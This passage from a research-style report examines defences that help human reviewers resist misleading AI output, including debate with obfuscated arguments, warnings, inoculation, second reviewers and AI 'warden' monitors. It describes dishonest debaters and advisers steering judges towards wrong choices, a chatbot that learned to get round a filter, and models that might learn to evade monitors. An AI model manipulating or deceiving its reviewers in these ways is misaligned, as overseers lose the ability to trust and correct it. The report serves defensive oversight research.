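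Models won more often when they argued for their own position, which supports the claim about lying. But another model that compared the arguments directly rated those against the debater's own position as better written. Models also tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour, regardless of their own position. When the two sides took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first without facing a reply.

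The evidence that honesty helps debaters win is fairly weak, because the judge was a language model rather than a person and may have shared the debaters' opinions. In that case, debaters arguing for their own position would have won more often even if they were equally good at defending the other side. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate led the judge to the truth.

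### Obfuscated arguments

An honest, skilled debater can lose to an obfuscated argument, a long one with a flaw that neither side can locate, even when the judge is unbiased. In many versions of debate, one system breaks a hard claim into smaller ones. The opponent picks a smaller claim that it thinks is false, and the two repeat the process until they reach a single step that the judge can check. This works only if the opponent can tell which of the smaller claims is false.

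In 2020, Beth Barnes used prime numbers to illustrate how a dishonest debater can win with an argument whose flaw the opponent can't locate. Human debaters at OpenAI had already won with such arguments. Suppose the dishonest debater says that a huge number is prime, splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the 1,000 claims must be false. But to find out which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If only one claim is false, a guess has a one in 1,000 chance of finding it, so the judge will almost certainly check a true claim and side with the dishonest debater.

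The judge can't reject every long argument that the other side distrusts, because honest debaters sometimes need long arguments too. The procedure creates this vulnerability, so a more intelligent or even perfectly rational judge would share it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a way round this problem. One system, the prover, still breaks the claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each step is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover can win only by picking a step where it can show that the estimate is wrong. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Together these estimates imply that about one of the 1,000 claims is false, which is enough to doubt that the number is prime. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't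 show that any particular estimate is wrong.

The proposal's mathematical proof assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the answers to individual steps don't overturn the conclusion. Many good arguments lack this property. For example, one false step can invalidate a mathematical proof. The UK AI Security Institute notes that nobody has tested the method in practice, and wants researchers to try it with people playing the roles. It also wants experiments on stability, because human judges might reach very different verdicts after small changes to what they read.

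## Whether warnings, training and changed procedures protect people

The simplest way to use a catalogue of techniques is to tell reviewers about them, but a technique can still work on people who know about it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) warned people that a number they had just seen could pull their estimates towards it, and found that it still did. People can't feel how far this effect, called anchoring, has moved their estimates, so they don't know how much to correct them. Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg (2017) found that a warning reduced the illusory truth effect but didn't remove it.

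### Warnings and labels

A short warning seems to help more against a chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a warning that AI models can sound confident while being wrong, may present only one side of an issue, and can follow instructions to persuade or manipulate. Their views changed 48% less than those of people who saw no warning (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

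That figure averages the percentage reductions across topics. In points, people who saw no warning moved by 8.4 on average, and the warning reduced the change by an average of 2.1, which suggests a reduction of only about a quarter. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently, but "about half" is less certain than the interval suggests.

In one of the two experiments, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference. People seem to have benefited from knowing that the model might have an agenda, without needing a description of its methods.

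Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning also made people resist good arguments. Participants' general trust in AI barely changed, but people can discount a true claim without trusting AI less in general. Katherine Clayton and colleagues found in 2020 that general warnings about misleading posts on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Reviewers may also gain less from a warning, because they already know the system can be wrong. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers knew this and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

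A label that names AI as the author gives readers less information, since it doesn't mention a motive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. The results are consistent with the AI label reducing the effect by up to about 2 points compared with no label.

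Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older participants were an exception to this result, as the message persuaded them less with the AI label than with the human one. The experiment took place in 2024, and people may react differently to AI now. The messages relied on evidence, which readers may find convincing whoever wrote it.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports mixed results from labelling text as AI-written. In one experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed that AI had written them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gallegos and colleagues, because people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds after reading it. Reviewers of AI systems already know who wrote what they are reading, so a label would give them no new information.

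### Inoculation

Inoculation shows people a weakened version of an attempt to mislead them, to prepare them for the real one. William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the two usual parts of inoculation: a warning that someone may try to mislead people, and an advance refutation of the misleading argument. In a study of climate misinformation, for example, researchers warned participants that some political groups mislead the public, then gave them facts that answered the misleading claim.

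Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden (2019) hoped to protect people against many false claims at once by teaching them common misinformation techniques. In their online game, *Bad News*, players learn six of these techniques, including polarisation and conspiracy theories, by spreading misinformation on an imitation social network. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers showed 90-second training videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users, and proposes similar training for people who use AI.

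A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that inoculation helps people resist arguments that the training didn't cover. This "umbrella protection" is encouraging for anyone worried about unknown techniques. But the meta-analysis is better evidence about new arguments on a familiar topic than about new ways of influencing people, which differ more from what people were trained to resist.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people that measured how long the effects of inoculation last. The table gives standardised effect sizes (d).

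| Type of inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with the best reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

(The paper's discussion puts the loss of the video's effect within two weeks, but its largest video experiment still found an effect after 29 days.)

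The text may have worked partly by giving people the answer. Among participants who read it before the misinformation, estimates of scientific agreement rose from 85% at the start to 92% at the end. Training can't give reviewers answers that the organisation doesn't know.

How well people remembered the training was the best predictor of how long its effect lasted. For the videos, the most effective reminder explained again how to spot the technique. Repeating the original video or stressing the danger added almost nothing. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier study in which the benefit of a game disappeared within two months, but lasted for three months when participants took repeated tests. An organisation that regularly slips known errors into reviewers' work to test their training might therefore also help them remember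 it.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Training can make people believe fewer false claims, either by helping them tell true claims from false ones or by making them suspicious of all claims, true ones included.

| | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| After training that makes her more suspicious | 60 | 20 | 1.1 |
| After training that improves her judgement | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |

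Both kinds of training halve her false-approval rate. The last column measures discrimination, her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of right outputs approved) − z(share of wrong outputs approved)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. The formula comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators. If the reviewer only becomes stricter, she approves fewer outputs of both kinds and d′ stays the same.

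When most outputs are correct, suspicion leads reviewers to reject many correct ones. For example, if ten of 100 outputs are wrong, a more suspicious reviewer might approve two of the wrong outputs instead of four, but reject 36 correct outputs instead of 18.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this kind of analysis to five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart. The games made players more likely to call any headline false.

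Proponents of inoculation responded with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that inoculation games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly convincing but notes that all the experiments came from the same extended research group. They could share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, in which case 33 experiments would provide little more evidence than one.

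People may also become more sceptical simply because a study contains more false items than true ones, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association. Reviewers usually see more true items than false ones, so the results of such a study may not apply to them.

Other evidence suggests modest benefits. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible (d = −0.36) and accurate information seem more credible (d = 0.20), but did not significantly change people's willingness to share misinformation. In a more demanding test, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation encouraging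 people to focus on accuracy improved judgements of only one of four kinds of statement, with an effect of 0.11.

Some common alternatives to inoculation do seem to make people doubt true claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. Only the American fact-checks improved people's ability to tell the two apart. When the researchers followed up with the American participants a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

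Inoculation probably improves people's judgement a little, at least on the kinds of headline in these tests. But a chatbot, unlike a headline, can switch to another trick when someone recognises the first.

### Training against biases and fraud

Some training targets people's biases instead of false claims. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a single session of training on several biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. A game with personal feedback reduced participants' bias scores by 32% immediately and by 24% two or three months later, while a video reduced them by about 19% both times. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave similar training to 290 graduate students. Students who had already taken the training were less likely to choose a biased solution to a business case, although nobody had told them the case tested for bias. These results are promising,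 but nobody was trying to mislead the students.

Training against fraudulent emails has been tested on a larger scale and more realistically, because an employer can send harmless imitations and count who clicks. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation. Whether employees had recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference to whether they fell for the emails. The organisation also showed training to people who had just clicked. *Phishing Training Falls Short*, by Witts, reports that training reduced the rate at which people fell for the emails by only 1.7% overall.

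About 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training page they saw after clicking, according to HR Dive, and a third closed it without engaging with it. The trial is therefore better evidence about training as employers usually deliver it than about what attentive people could learn.

Even a low failure rate adds up. Over the ten campaigns, 56% of employees clicked at least one malicious link, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*. If everyone were equally susceptible, a failure rate of just 8% per email would produce that total, since

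1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

But some employees were evidently more susceptible than others. More than a quarter failed at least twice, whereas about 18% would have if everyone had been equally likely to fail each time. Extra protection for the most susceptible people might therefore help more here than against anchoring, where researchers have had trouble identifying such people.

In an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Showing people training after they clicked on simulated phishing emails did not make them more resistant, and could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that such training can leave employees overconfident, which may be one reason. It also points out that simulated emails remind people of the danger and make them worry about consequences,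 so any benefit need not come from what the training teaches.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a smaller 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues that compared teaching rules for recognising fraud with mindfulness training, which encouraged people to pause and think about what a message was asking them to do. Ten days later, people with mindfulness training were less likely to fall for a request for their university password than those who had learned more rules or had no training. Pausing could also help against tricks that the rules don't cover.

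### Procedures that don't rely on individual resistance

The most useful finding from Lain and colleagues' trial concerned reporting. Employees could flag suspicious emails, and their combined reports identified new campaigns quickly without creating too much work for the company. If 100 people receive the same email and each has only a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

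1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

An organisation can detect a fraudulent message if just one person notices it, although the fraudster also needs only one person to click. Similarly, people overseeing an AI system can show an important output to several reviewers and investigate if any of them objects.

The benefit depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If each approves a share f of wrong outputs, and r is the correlation between their decisions on those outputs, the share that two reviewers both approve is

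f² + r × f × (1 − f)

If two reviewers each approve 30% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve 9% of wrong outputs. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will approve 19.5%. A technique that misleads almost everyone raises the correlation, so a second reviewer helps least against the most reliable techniques. Requiring two approvals also blocks more correct outputs. The UK AI Security Institute suggests experiments on combining several raters' judgements. These experiments would need to include a model that tries to mislead all the raters.

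To prevent confirmation bias, reviewers could also form their own view of a subject before they see the model's answer. The closest tests of this proposal used AI systems that made ordinary mistakes. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made people think before relying on an AI recommendation, for example by having them decide first or wait for the advice. These participants followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. A test closer to oversight would have reviewers finish their research before they saw the model's answer.

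Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested limits on length and speed against AI persuasion, and found that a model held to the human debaters' pace lost its lead over them. The participants were discussing political opinions, not checking work. To help reviewers, a limit would have to prevent more false approvals than it caused rejections of correct outputs.

Fact-checking tools assess whether a model's claims are true, however persuasively it makes them. They can't do much about a true statement chosen to mislead, and they make mistakes. A checker that is right about 95% of factual claims will misjudge about two in a conversation that contains 37. Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks on imitation Facebook posts, so their results don't show how well a tool would work during a conversation with a persuasive model.

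Paraphrasing an AI's output in plain language might remove the influence of its tone. Nobody seems to have tested this against AI persuasion, and there is reason to expect limited results. In Fan and colleagues' study, the explanations that won the most trust for wrong answers were already neutral in tone, so a paraphrase would barely change them. Paraphrasing would help more against a technique that depended on exact wording, even if nobody had discovered the technique, provided that the paraphrasing model didn't reproduce the effect.

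### An AI adviser for the user

One AI model can watch for manipulation while a person talks to another. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent open, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to choose. In two of the four, the adviser secretly tried to steer them towards a bad choice. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private advice but couldn't block anything.

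The dishonest adviser succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The success rate fell most for investments, by 45 percentage points, and least for hiring, by 19 points, which could have been due to chance.

People with a warden were also 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision with an honest adviser. The warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for manipulation. Whether it is worth using therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If being manipulated does k times as much damage as wrongly rejecting honest advice, the warden is worthwhile when the share of manipulative conversations exceeds

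8.6 / (8.6 + 35 × k)

That is about one conversation in five when k is 1, and about one in 200 when k is 50. A warden therefore makes more sense for deciding whether to give an agent access to confidential files than for everyday questions.

The warden was a weaker model than the adviser, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. In more than 16,000 simulated conversations, with AI models playing the users, wardens reduced the success rate of capable dishonest models from 34.7% to 12.3%. But the advisers had not trained against the warden. With enough such training, a model might learn to manipulate people in ways the warden misses, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to get round a filter.

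### Predicting when a reviewer will be misled

A more ambitious proposal is to use a model of human judgement to identify claims likely to mislead a reviewer. Developers could train the model on records of people's choices in psychology experiments and on reviewers' past mistakes. During a debate, the model would estimate the risk of each claim as the two debaters made it. The organisation could then withhold a risky claim, or show it with a warning and ask the reviewer to reconsider.

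No one has shown that such a model works on open-ended arguments. Li and Yin's model predicted most of their participants' decisions, but those were simple choices between two options. Rare mistakes are also hard to predict without many false alarms. Suppose 50 claims in 1,000 would mislead the judge, and the model flags 70% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 35 misleading claims and 95 harmless ones. If the judge saw all 130 warnings, she might learn to ignore them or become suspicious of everything.

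The same model could help someone mislead reviewers, just as Li and Yin's method could harm or improve people's decisions depending on the goal they gave it. Penalising an AI system for every flagged claim could also teach it to make misleading claims that the model doesn't flag. Keeping the model private, and using it to select outputs for further review instead of to train the AI system, would reduce both risks but not remove them.

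### Which defences need a known technique

A defence can work against an unknown technique if it acts on something the technique needs, such as the reviewer's time or her reliance on a single source. The table gives the evidence so far and a judgement of how much each defence depends on knowing the technique.

| Defence | Test against AI persuasion | Does the technique have to be known? |
|---|---|---|
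| General warning | Yes; reduced changes in political views | No |
| AI label | Yes; no detectable effect overall | No, but the label does little |
| Inoculation | No; tests used misinformation | Mostly, with some carry-over to new arguments |
| Debiasing and anti-fraud training | No | Mostly; a habit of pausing may be an exception |
| Shorter, slower messages | Yes; reduced changes in political views | No, if it depends on volume or speed |
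| Judging before seeing the answer | No; tests used ordinary AI errors | No |
| Independent second reviewer | Proposed | No, unless it works on both reviewers |
| Fact-checking | No; tests used social media posts | No, if it relies on false claims |
| Plain paraphrase | Proposed | No, if it depends on wording |
| AI warden | Yes; roughly halved successful manipulation | Partly; the warden has to notice something wrong |
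| Model that predicts reviewers' errors | Proposed | Mostly; it learns from recorded errors |

Researchers could test these judgements by developing training, a warden or an error-predicting model with only some of the techniques in a catalogue, then measuring how well it protected people against the rest. A large drop in protection would suggest that the defence worked only against the techniques used to develop it. A small drop would be less conclusive, because even the omitted techniques would be ones that people had already thought of.
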